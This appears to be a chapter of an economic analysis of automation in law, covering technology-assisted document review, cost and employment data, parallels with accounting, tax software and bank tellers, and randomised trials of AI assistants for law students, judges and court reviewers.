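Cheaper labour could reduce the cost of document review only so far. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a policy research organisation, thought that rates for American contract lawyers would probably fall no further. The fastest claimed speed for human review was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim a page and a half and understand half of it. Reviewers were also inconsistent. When seven teams of lawyers with the same training judged the same 28,000 documents,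 grouped into 12,000 families, the share they marked as relevant ranged from 23% to 54%.

### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, also known as predictive coding, replaces most of the reading with a statistical prediction. The first court ruling to accept it, by Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, sets out the procedure in detail. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. MSL's plan had five steps:

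1. Lawyers mark a first batch of documents as relevant or not, which gives the software a "seed set". MSL's senior lawyers marked a random sample of 2,399 emails, others they had picked by judgement, the top fifty results of various keyword searches, and about 4,000 more that they found with the plaintiffs' keywords.
2. The software estimates which features of a document, such as particular words or groups of words, go with the lawyers' "relevant" marks. The lawyers mark more documents and the software revises its estimates. MSL proposed seven rounds of at least 500 documents, and Peck reserved the power to order more if the predictions had not settled.
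3. The software scores every document from 0 to 100 and ranks the whole collection.
4. The lawyers choose a cut-off, read the documents above it and discard the rest.
5. The lawyers read a random sample of the discards, again 2,399 in this case, to see what they have missed.

Newer systems merge the steps. Lawyers keep reading the highest-ranked documents, the software retrains on each decision, and the work stops when none of the top-ranked documents are relevant.

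To see how the cut-off affects cost, suppose a company has a million documents, 20,000 of them relevant, and pays $5 for each document a lawyer reads. Suppose also that the lawyers make no mistakes.

| Documents read, from the top of the ranking | Relevant ones found | Recall | Precision | Reading cost | Cost of each extra relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% | 60% | $100,000 | $8.33 |
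| 40,000 | 16,000 | 80% | 40% | $200,000 | $25 |
| 80,000 | 18,000 | 90% | 22.5% | $400,000 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100% | 2% | $5,000,000 | $2,300 |

In a real case nobody knows how many documents are relevant, so the lawyers have to estimate recall. Suppose they stop at 40,000 documents, having found 16,000 relevant ones, then read a random 2,400 of the 960,000 discards and find ten more. That is 0.42% of the sample, which implies about 4,000 missed documents and a recall of 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 4,000), or 80%. Because this estimate is based on only ten documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%.

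MSL wanted to fix the cut-off at 40,000 documents in advance, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this "a pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many important documents fell below the cut-off. MSL also had to show the plaintiffs every document it used for training, including irrelevant ones, except those that were privileged (protected as confidential between lawyer and client).

In February 2012 Peck held that computer-assisted review was now "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases". He had argued for the method in a trade magazine the year before. The plaintiffs objected to his orders, but a district judge upheld them in April, according to Ediscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* (2012).

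### Accuracy against human readers

The evidence that led people to accept technology-assisted review came from a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used the 2009 results for five mock discovery requests, which teams had answered from 836,165 emails and attachments of the bankrupt energy company Enron. It compared two teams' software-assisted results with the judgements of law students and professional reviewers, who had marked samples of the same collection by hand.

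| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision is far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall is not statistically significant. The software-assisted teams read 1.9% of the documents on average. Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged only 4% of them debatable. One of the missed documents was an email about fantasy football dues, in a request about football and gambling.

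Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they thought those two were the most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had taken part in one of them, the University of Waterloo's. Their result therefore shows what skilled users could do, and ordinary firms using commercial products may have done much worse. Several participants achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure, according to the competition's official overview for 2011, as quoted by the software vendor CloudNine.

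### Where the money went

RAND collected cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing the files 19%, and collecting them 8%. Outside law firms accounted for about 70% of the spending, vendors for 26%, and the companies' own departments for 4%. RAND warns that neither the companies nor the cases are a representative sample.

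Review was the obvious place to save money because it made up 73% of the cost. RAND cites a test by Equivio, a software vendor, in which predictive coding would have saved about 80% of the lawyers' review hours. That would cut the total bill by 58%, before the price of the software. Yet none of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review. RAND's reasons included doubts about its accuracy and likely resistance from outside counsel. Law firms had good reason to resist because they were receiving most of the money.

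The cost per document fell. Markoff's article describes a Californian company that helped analyse 1.5 million documents in 2011 for less than $100,000, or under 7 cents each. That is less than a fifth of the studios' 37 cents in 1978, even before allowing for inflation. But the 1978 figure mostly paid for people to read the documents, while the 2011 figure probably covers only the sorting. Each document that a lawyer still had to read cost $5, by MSL's estimate.

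Whether companies' total discovery bills fell is less clear, because the number of documents was also rising. MSL's three million emails came from about thirty employees, in a case with five named plaintiffs. Reading them all at $5 each would have cost $15 million, which no company would have paid, so a comparison with full manual review exaggerates the client's saving. The realistic alternative was a keyword search and contract lawyers, which would have cost less than full review but missed much more. Part of the gain from better software therefore went to the opponent, who received a more complete set of documents. RAND's cases date from before the companies it studied adopted predictive coding, so they cannot show whether bills later fell.

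The clear gain for clients came from buying document review separately. RAND found that legal departments were taking control of the first pass through the documents and giving it to vendors and specialist firms instead of their usual outside counsel. Most of the companies also planned to bring other discovery tasks in-house. This fits the theory that law firms keep the least of the gains on tasks that clients can separate from the rest of a case.

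### Which workers lost the task

Recht (2011), in *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost*, reposted Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". The article's boldest forecast was that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once needed 500.

Remus and Levy (2017) find in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* that law firms had already passed much of their document review to cheaper contract lawyers by the time of the 2008 financial crisis. They also analysed invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015. Document review made up 4.1% of the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers and 3.6% at smaller firms. If software had removed all of this work, the largest firms would have lost about one billable hour in 25.

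The software therefore competed mainly with contract reviewers, who do not appear in the invoices. Senior lawyers at first gained a little work marking the training documents, but Remus and Levy heard that firms soon gave this task to juniors too.

Total legal employment did not fall. The economist James Bessen wrote in an article reprinted by MTLC, a technology trade association, that the United States had added more than 50,000 paralegal and legal-support jobs and a quarter of a million lawyers since 2000, while discovery software grew into a billion-dollar business. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) argues that software usually automates only part of an occupation, so the occupation can still grow if demand is elastic enough. Across American occupations since 1980, average computer use was associated with 1.7% faster employment growth a year. But occupations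 grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more, and after allowing for this the net gain was 0.45%.

Bessen's figures show that legal employment did not collapse, but they don't isolate the effect of discovery software. Contract reviewers and tax associates both count as lawyers, so the total can rise even as reviewers lose work. The number of paralegals may also have grown because firms gave them work that lawyers used to do. Mark Liberman, the linguist who writes Language Log, thought in 2011 that the recession and law schools' over-recruiting explained most of young lawyers' troubles, and discovery software very little.

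### Research databases and online forms

Online research came much earlier and caused less argument. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main American databases, let lawyers search for cases by keyword, but keyword searches miss relevant cases here too. Both companies therefore pay people to summarize each case and maintain an index of legal topics. Remus and Levy point out that this makes the database expensive to build, so a few companies build one and sell access to everyone else. Sellers in a market with high fixed costs and few competitors tend to keep a good share of the gain. Fastcase, a later entrant, avoided much of the cost by ranking cases largely by how often other cases cite them.

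Law firms billed 0.5% of their hours as legal research in Remus and Levy's data. The share of time lawyers spent on research is probably higher. One interviewee said that clients dislike seeing research on an invoice, so partners may relabel it as analysis or leave it off. If research time mostly goes unbilled, faster research helps the firm more than the client.

According to a 2014 study quoted in *Four Futures of Legal Automation*, lawyers as a group prospered through the arrival of online research, word processing, standard forms and electronic filing, and a law degree still brought a large earnings premium. The tools evidently did not prevent this prosperity, though this does not prove that they caused it.

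Online forms reach people who may never meet a lawyer. LegalZoom customers choose a document, such as a will, a divorce petition or company formation papers, and the website fills in the text from their answers to questions. Lawyers had worked from templates for decades, so Remus and Levy expected only a moderate effect on law firms' own drafting. In their view, selling forms directly to the public affected solo practitioners and small firms.

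Customers who use an online form instead of hiring a lawyer save the difference in price, and the lawyer loses a fee. No lawyer loses a fee when the customer would otherwise have gone without a document such as a will. Remus and Levy cite estimates that more than 75% of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet, so there could be many customers in this second group. Both groups risk using a form that doesn't suit their situation, which a lawyer would have been paid to notice. Disputes over whether websites may give legal help at all also restricted what online form companies could sell.

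### Why law did not become cheaper

Measured productivity in US law fell between 2007 and 2013, after decades of databases, word processing and search software. Remus and Levy cite US national accounts figures in which the inflation-adjusted output of legal services fell by 0.6% a year over that period. The number of lawyers rose by 1.9% a year. Output per lawyer therefore fell by about 2.5% a year, or 14% over the six years.

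Much of that fall must have come from the recession, which left lawyers short of work. The same source's figure of 12.8% annual growth from 1990 to 2007 is not credible, since it would mean that legal output rose almost eightfold. It may be the total for the whole period, or about 0.7% a year. Statisticians also calculate real output by adjusting revenue for price changes, so they largely miss improvements in quality. A search that finds 77% of the relevant documents instead of 20% counts as the same output if the fee is the same.

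Hourly rates also kept rising. The cost disease Henderson describes explains how this can happen even while lawyers become more efficient. Suppose output per worker grows 3% a year in manufacturing and 0.5% in law, and pay grows 3% in both because law firms have to compete for graduates. The cost of making a refrigerator stays level, while the cost of a legal matter rises about 2.5% a year. After thirty years, lawyers get 16% more done per hour, but legal work costs twice as much as before relative to refrigerators.

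Computers could not raise lawyers' productivity fast enough to escape this, partly because they sped up tasks that take up little of lawyers' time. Document review and research together made up 4.6% of the time billed by the largest firms. Research presumably took a larger share before the databases existed, so that figure understates the past effect. Lawyers also used the time they saved to do more work, and the volume of documents grew along with the capacity to search them.

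### Software that also drafts and reasons

Software that drafts and analyses can affect a much larger share of billed hours. In the same invoices, document drafting was 5.0% of the largest firms' hours, legal writing 11.4%, and legal analysis and strategy 28.5%. Together with review and research, these come to 49.5%. AI now writes research memos, although Remus and Levy expected legal writing to resist automation because it needed conceptual creativity that computers lacked. The small effect of discovery software on total employment is therefore a weak guide to the effect of software that can do part of the work in about half of billed hours.

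In Autor and Thompson's account of expertise, software has opposite effects on pay depending on whether it takes over routine reading or skilled drafting.

A memo written by software is also harder to check than a document review. In a review, a lawyer can sample 2,400 of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed, and in the MSL case the other side could inspect the training documents. With a memo, a lawyer can check that each cited case exists and supports the point, but has no discards to sample for arguments the software left out. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's test were in much the same position, since they judged the search by what it had found.

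## Automation in accounting, tax preparation and banking

Spreadsheets, tax software and cash machines each took over much of an occupation's daily work in the 1980s and 1990s. Enough time has passed to see how jobs, pay and prices changed afterwards, but it is too early to know the effects of software that drafts legal documents.

### Spreadsheets and accountants

Before spreadsheets, changing one number in a budget meant recalculating by hand every total that depended on it. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, did in seconds work that had taken a person a day, according to a report on the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2015). Because clients could now find out cheaply what would happen if they hired more staff, cut a price or borrowed money, they asked for more of this analysis and paid accountants to do it.

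The United States has about 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, citing the podcast Planet Money. That is a net gain of 200,000 jobs, but the new jobs probably did not go to the clerks who lost theirs. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, and their median pay was $81,680 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. Clerks typically have some college education but no degree, and their median pay was $50,670 in 2025, according to the bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

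The clerks who remained did better than one might expect. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson compare them with stock and inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers could also do.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

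Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed training to solve. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

The 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay is a rise in the average, not in the pay of each person who was a clerk in 1980. If the lowest-paid clerks left first, the average would go up without anybody earning more. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of jobs may have fallen because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, but that alone would not explain why pay rose.

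Much of the gain from spreadsheets went to businesses, which got more financial analysis for their money, and to people with accounting degrees. The first vendors kept little of it. VisiCalc lost its market to Lotus 1-2-3 within a few years, and Lotus later lost it to Microsoft's Excel.

### AI in accounting firms

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied generative AI in bookkeeping, using a survey of 277 accountants and the transaction records of 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as checking quality and talking to clients. Their firms closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The company that makes the software supplied the records, and accountants who chose to use AI may have been more efficient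 already.

If a bookkeeping firm charges each client a fixed monthly fee and its accountants each serve 55% more clients, it earns 55% more revenue per accountant until competitors cut their prices. Experienced accountants gained the most. They stepped in when the software reported low confidence in an answer, while junior staff tended to accept the answer anyway, according to Stanford GSB.

Evidence from auditing, the independent checking of a company's accounts, goes back further but is mixed on jobs. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) found that audit firms that invested one standard deviation more in AI had 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, while audit fees fell by only 0.9%. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) used 407,000 résumés to follow 648 American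 audit offices from 2011 to 2019. Offices that hired AI specialists ended up with 4.3% more auditors than those that had not, mostly at junior and middle levels.

Law and Shen argue that the earlier result may not be robust if the analysis doesn't control for both a firm's size and whether it is one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. The two are closely correlated, which may make the effect of AI look more certain than it is. Their own method also has a weakness, because a growing office is more likely to hire specialists of every kind. Their result held when they tried to correct for this using the local supply of AI workers. Neither study covers generative AI.

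The two studies differ less on price. Law and Shen found no evidence that clients' total costs fell, and the 11 audit partners they interviewed said fees had not dropped. The partners attributed this to the cost of the technology, unchanged audit standards and higher pay.

Clients seem to gain more when they own the software. Daniela De la Parra and colleagues studied about 6,800 public companies from 2014 to 2023. Companies that hired people to build or run AI in their own accounting departments advertised fewer accounting jobs and typically paid about $425,000 less for audits, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession*. A plausible reason is that auditors can check tidier records faster.

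A client that understands the work can also demand a lower price. The Big Four firm KPMG told its auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to switch auditors, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI may explain only part of the cut. Average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries surveyed by the data company Ideagen Audit Analytics.

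Two months after that report, KPMG announced plans to cut 10% of its American audit partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026). If profits hold steady, each remaining partner will receive a larger share.

### Tax software and free filing

Lower prices could not create much new demand for tax returns, because Americans have to file one a year whatever the price. Consumer programs such as Intuit's TurboTax ask questions, choose the forms, do the arithmetic and submit the return. They mostly replaced pencil and paper. Paid preparers still handle slightly more than half of individual returns, though accounting firms have cut 6,840 tax preparer jobs, or 8.6%, according to CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted*.

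Suppose a preparer charges $250 for a return and the software costs $90. A customer who switches to the software saves $160 but spends an evening answering questions. Selling one more copy costs the vendor a few dollars, so it keeps most of the $90. Strong competition would push the price towards that cost, but Intuit and H&R Block sell most of the consumer tax software in the United States. Customers also have a reason to stay with the same program, because it already holds last year's figures. H&R Block also owns a large chain of tax offices, so a very cheap program could take customers from its own preparers.

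The government could offer the same service for free. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, promised a group of software companies that it would not build its own filing program. In return, the companies offered free versions to people on lower incomes, but only a few per cent of those eligible used them. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all fifty states that it had lured customers by promising free filing and then steered them into paid products. It admitted no wrongdoing. Customers received roughly $30 each.

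The IRS dropped its promise in 2019 and opened its own free program, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025. It withdrew the program before the 2026 filing season. In the example above, a free public program would move the $90 from the vendor to the taxpayer. Courts already do something similar for simple disputes by publishing free forms, like the one the tenant used to answer her eviction case.

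### Cash machines, then phones

American banks had installed about 100,000 cash machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as paying out cash and accepting deposits. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

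*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives two reasons why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers' jobs. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because they got to know customers and sold them other financial products.

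Bessen's figures imply that the number of tellers at urban banks fell by 7% rather than grew. Each branch had 13 tellers for every 20 before, and there were 1.43 times as many branches, which gives 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93 times as many tellers. Branches would have had to increase by 54% to keep the number level, so the growth in teller jobs must have come from elsewhere or from other years. In the 1980s and 1990s, states and Congress also lifted many restrictions on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines.

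Mobile banking then removed the need to visit a branch. The share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to Schickling (2026) in *Vanguard Chief Economist*. Schickling adds that the change also depended on a law passed in 2000 that made electronic signatures as valid as ink ones.

The United States had 544,150 tellers in May 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. By May 2023 the number had fallen 37% to 340,820, according to a later bureau count. In *Tellers*, the bureau expects another 13% fall between 2025 and 2035.

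Median pay for the remaining tellers went from $24,590 in 2011 to $43,030 in 2025, a rise of about 23% after inflation. This may reflect harder work at the counter, but low-paid workers in general also got large raises after the pandemic.

People often repeat that bank teller jobs did not fall at first as cash machines spread, but leave out the later decline. The first part is surprising because it contradicts a common belief. In 2011 President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers, and the economist who writes Conversable Economist would also have guessed that teller jobs had fallen. Bessen's article appeared in 2015, when the decline was only a few years old. The decline makes a less interesting story because most people would have expected it from the start.

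People also kept repeating the story after the facts had changed. In 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* contrasted tellers with travel agents, whose jobs had mostly disappeared, and said that tellers had survived mobile banking. By then the number of full-time tellers had fallen from 332,000 in 2010 to 241,000, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Employed full time*.

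### Four conditions that decide who gains

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these cases.

| | Accounting | Tax preparation | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did buyers want more at a lower price? | Yes, much more analysis | No, one return a year | Yes, more branches, until phones replaced them |
| Were the remaining tasks expert? | Yes, for accountants and the remaining clerks | Partly, on complicated returns | Partly, in sales and unusual problems |
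| Could buyers switch easily? | Yes for software, less so for auditors | Less easily, with last year's data in the program | Yes, once they could bank by phone |
| Who owned the technology? | Anyone who bought a copy | A few vendors selling to the public | Banks |
| Who gained most? | Businesses and accountants | Vendors, and people who did their own returns | Banks and their customers |

Law has plenty of unmet demand from households, many of which now go without legal help. Companies may also skip some legal work, such as reading their smaller supplier contracts. But accountants got more work because clients could ask questions cheaply, and a law firm that keeps its fixed fee unchanged gives clients no reason to ask for more.

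Law firm associates could fare like either kind of clerk, depending on whether AI takes over the routine part of their work or the judgment. Some junior accountants accepted doubtful answers from the software, so checking its work seems to take experience, which favours senior lawyers for now.

Large companies can do what KPMG did, especially when they choose a firm for a new matter. Changing lawyers in the middle of a lawsuit is expensive because the new firm has to learn the case. Individuals are more like taxpayers, who buy one service at a time and have little bargaining power.

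Law firms and their clients can both buy AI. The audit studies suggest that clients gain little when only the firm has the software, and more when the clients use it themselves. Vendors could keep a large share of the gains, as in tax preparation, if a few of them came to dominate the market.

Schickling thinks AI's effect on jobs is still at the cash machine stage, when technology speeds up tasks inside an organisation but doesn't change how customers deal with it. In law, the equivalent of mobile banking would be clients getting answers without going to a law firm.

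### Where the comparison with law fails

The law protects lawyers from competition more than it protects tax preparers or bank tellers. In most American states, anyone can prepare tax returns for money, and software companies can sell directly to taxpayers. Generally, only licensed lawyers can give legal advice, so a company that wants to replace a law firm needs a change in the rules, much as fully digital banking needed the law on electronic signatures. Auditing is more like legal work, because public companies must buy an audit from a registered accounting firm. Audit fees have barely fallen, which suggests that the price of a required service may not drop much even when the service becomes cheaper to produce.

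Unlike a litigant, a taxpayer or bank customer also has no opponent who buys the same software. Suppose two companies are fighting over $500,000 with even chances of winning, and AI has cut each side's legal bill by $24,000. If one side spends that money on extra motions and document requests, its chance of winning rises to 60%, which is worth $50,000. The other side then does the same, and the chances return to 50%. Both clients are back to their old bills, and their lawyers keep their hours. Neither client can safely stop alone, because it would save $24,000 but lose $50,000 in expected winnings. The court may get a better argued case, but it has more to read.

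Legal clients often cannot tell whether they got good work. A bank customer can count the cash, and the tax agency usually catches wrong arithmetic, though a taxpayer may never notice a missed deduction. A client who loses a lawsuit may not know whether the lawyer or the case was to blame. Clients who cannot judge the work tend to rely on a firm's reputation, so a cheaper firm with better software has a harder time attracting them. KPMG could press its auditor for a discount partly because it sells audits itself. A company with experienced in-house lawyers is similarly able to judge legal work and negotiate its price, but a tenant choosing a lawyer for the first time is not.

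## Experiments and benchmark tests of AI on legal tasks

The economic examples assumed that AI takes 40 hours off a 100-hour matter. To measure the real saving, researchers run randomised trials in which they give people legal tasks and randomly choose who may use AI. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their work probably comes from the AI. Other researchers give the tasks to the AI alone and mark its answers.

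### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a language model affects legal work. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota Law School enrolled for the summer of 2023, and 59 finished. After about two hours of training on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, they drafted four documents typical of a junior lawyer's work: a complaint for a federal lawsuit, a house-painting contract, a page of an employee handbook and a memo on whether a product needed an allergy warning. Half the students used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

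| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Grade without (out of 4) | Grade with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | 3.14 | 3.31 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | 2.92 | 2.85 |

With GPT-4, the students worked faster on every task, but only their grades on the contract rose by a statistically significant amount, about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. The four tasks together took 512 minutes without GPT-4 and 415 with it, a saving of 19%. The memo, which took nearly half the total time, gained the least.

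GPT-4 also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students. If two students' unaided grades on another task differed by one point, the better one could expect to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint when neither used AI, but only 0.16 points higher when both did. Time savings were about the same for fast and slow workers. The narrower gap in grades fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI which only advises helps the least knowledgeable most. If the gap also narrows in law firms, associates with average grades would become closer substitutes for those with excellent grades. Clients of cheaper firms would benefit, and the graduates whom firms now pay extra to recruit would lose some of their advantage.

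The trial has some weaknesses. Twenty-two participants dropped out and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list, which may have made the groups less alike. The students also timed themselves, and they had an incentive to stop early because they earned a flat $300 and were told to imagine a client who wanted a small bill. An associate with an annual billable-hours target has the opposite incentive and might save less time with the same software.

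### Newer tools and better work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a commercial legal product that bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, two with each tool and two with no AI. The tasks, which the researchers developed with practising lawyers, included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

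In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. A 50% gain means doing the same work in a third less time, and a 130% gain means 57% less. The quality of the work also improved, so some of the gain may reflect better work rather than time saved. The paper's first draft gave a wider range, from 34% to 140%, so accounts written in 2025 may quote different figures.

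Needham reports that students using AI did considerably better work on four of the six tasks. The improvements came in litigation tasks, not in the contract task, which was the only one where GPT-4 had clearly raised grades in the earlier trial. Neither experiment is therefore a sound basis for concluding that AI is good at one kind of legal drafting and bad at another. The o1-preview model improved the legal analysis on three tasks but introduced more hallucinations (invented or false material). Students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students working without AI.

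Two law firms and the two universities paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, supplied their products free but gave no money.

### Working without the AI afterwards

If lawyers think less when they use AI, they might save time on one task and lose it on the next. Nicholas Bednar and three Minnesota colleagues tested this with about 100 second- and third-year law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students played associates at a law firm. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four stages:

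1. The students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini and the other did not.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about the rule in ten minutes, with no AI and no sources.
3. Everyone had up to an hour to apply the rule to a new set of facts without AI, but could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

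In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, the group of students that began with Gemini finished the first memo sooner and scored 50% to 70% higher on it. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the rule less well afterwards, but they understood it no less well and also wrote better second memos without AI. Part of that advantage may have come from having their better first memos beside them.

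In the last stage, students with weak memos improved them, while those with strong memos often made them slightly worse. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, thinks tiredness and time pressure may have contributed, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The result is discouraging for firms that plan to have senior lawyers polish their own work with AI, since senior lawyers are the most likely to start with a good draft. The experiment lasted less than three hours, so it provides little evidence of how years of AI help would affect the training of associates.

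### Judges, legal aid and a commercial firm

By far the largest of these trials took place in Pakistan's courts, where 2.26 million cases were pending at the end of 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines GPT-4 with a large collection of Pakistani legal material. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. One got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training.

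Pakistani judges who received the targeted training were more likely to start using the AI assistant and keep using it. The number of cases resolved rose by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). That estimate comes from comparing districts with more of these judges to districts with fewer. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

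The 6.3% gain is much smaller than the time savings in the student trials, but it covers a judge's whole job, which also includes holding hearings, listening to witnesses and waiting for lawyers who are not ready. The gain went to people waiting for a decision, who paid nothing extra for it.

Legal aid lawyers don't charge their clients, so any time they save can go to people they would otherwise turn away. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people in the field up to two months' access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive, but only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Participants judged their own productivity, and all of them got the tools. Only the extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, was randomly assigned.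 The trial is therefore evidence that such support helps people use AI, but much weaker evidence of how many more clients an office could serve.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes work with New Jersey's public defender office, which represents people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. The researchers tried using Google's NotebookLM to answer legal questions directly, but found the answers too inaccurate and too hard to verify. They turned instead to a search tool for briefs that the office's own lawyers had already written and trusted.

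The London law firm Ashurst tested AI with its lawyers over about five months and reported that it halved drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says*. Ashurst designed the trial itself and has a reason to advertise that it uses AI well. It also has a reason not to exaggerate the time saved, because clients may ask to pay less for drafting.

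### Reading debt-collection files

Unlike the software used in technology-assisted review, a language model can answer a legal question about a file and point to the passage that supports its answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared people, a model and the two together on this kind of task.

A court can issue a default judgment for the side that sued when the other side never responds. Los Angeles's main trial court handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgments each year in debt cases, and its lawyers spend about four minutes on each. They have to check, for example, that the debt is not too old and that the company suing owns it. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies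 that should have reduced the amount.

In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training. Each then reviewed 12 files, averaging about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements, with a limit of ten minutes a file. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence. These students were 25.9% faster than those working alone and averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 88%. The assistant by itself was 93% accurate.

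Accuracy is a poor guide here because most files meet most requirements, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would also have scored 94%. It is better to count missed failures and false alarms separately. Each group completed 204 reviews, which contained 89 failures to meet a requirement, and the published rates imply the following totals.

| | Defects found, out of 89 | Sound items wrongly rejected |
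|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 67 | about 143 |
| Students with the assistant | 75 | about 76 |
| Approving everything unread | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound items, which helps the companies collecting the debts. Debtors benefited from the eight extra defects that were found. In the real court, an assistant that pointed out defects to staff would probably help mostly debtors, because staff seem to approve too much. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to block the judgment. The students, by contrast, had a checklist and more time, and rejected too much.

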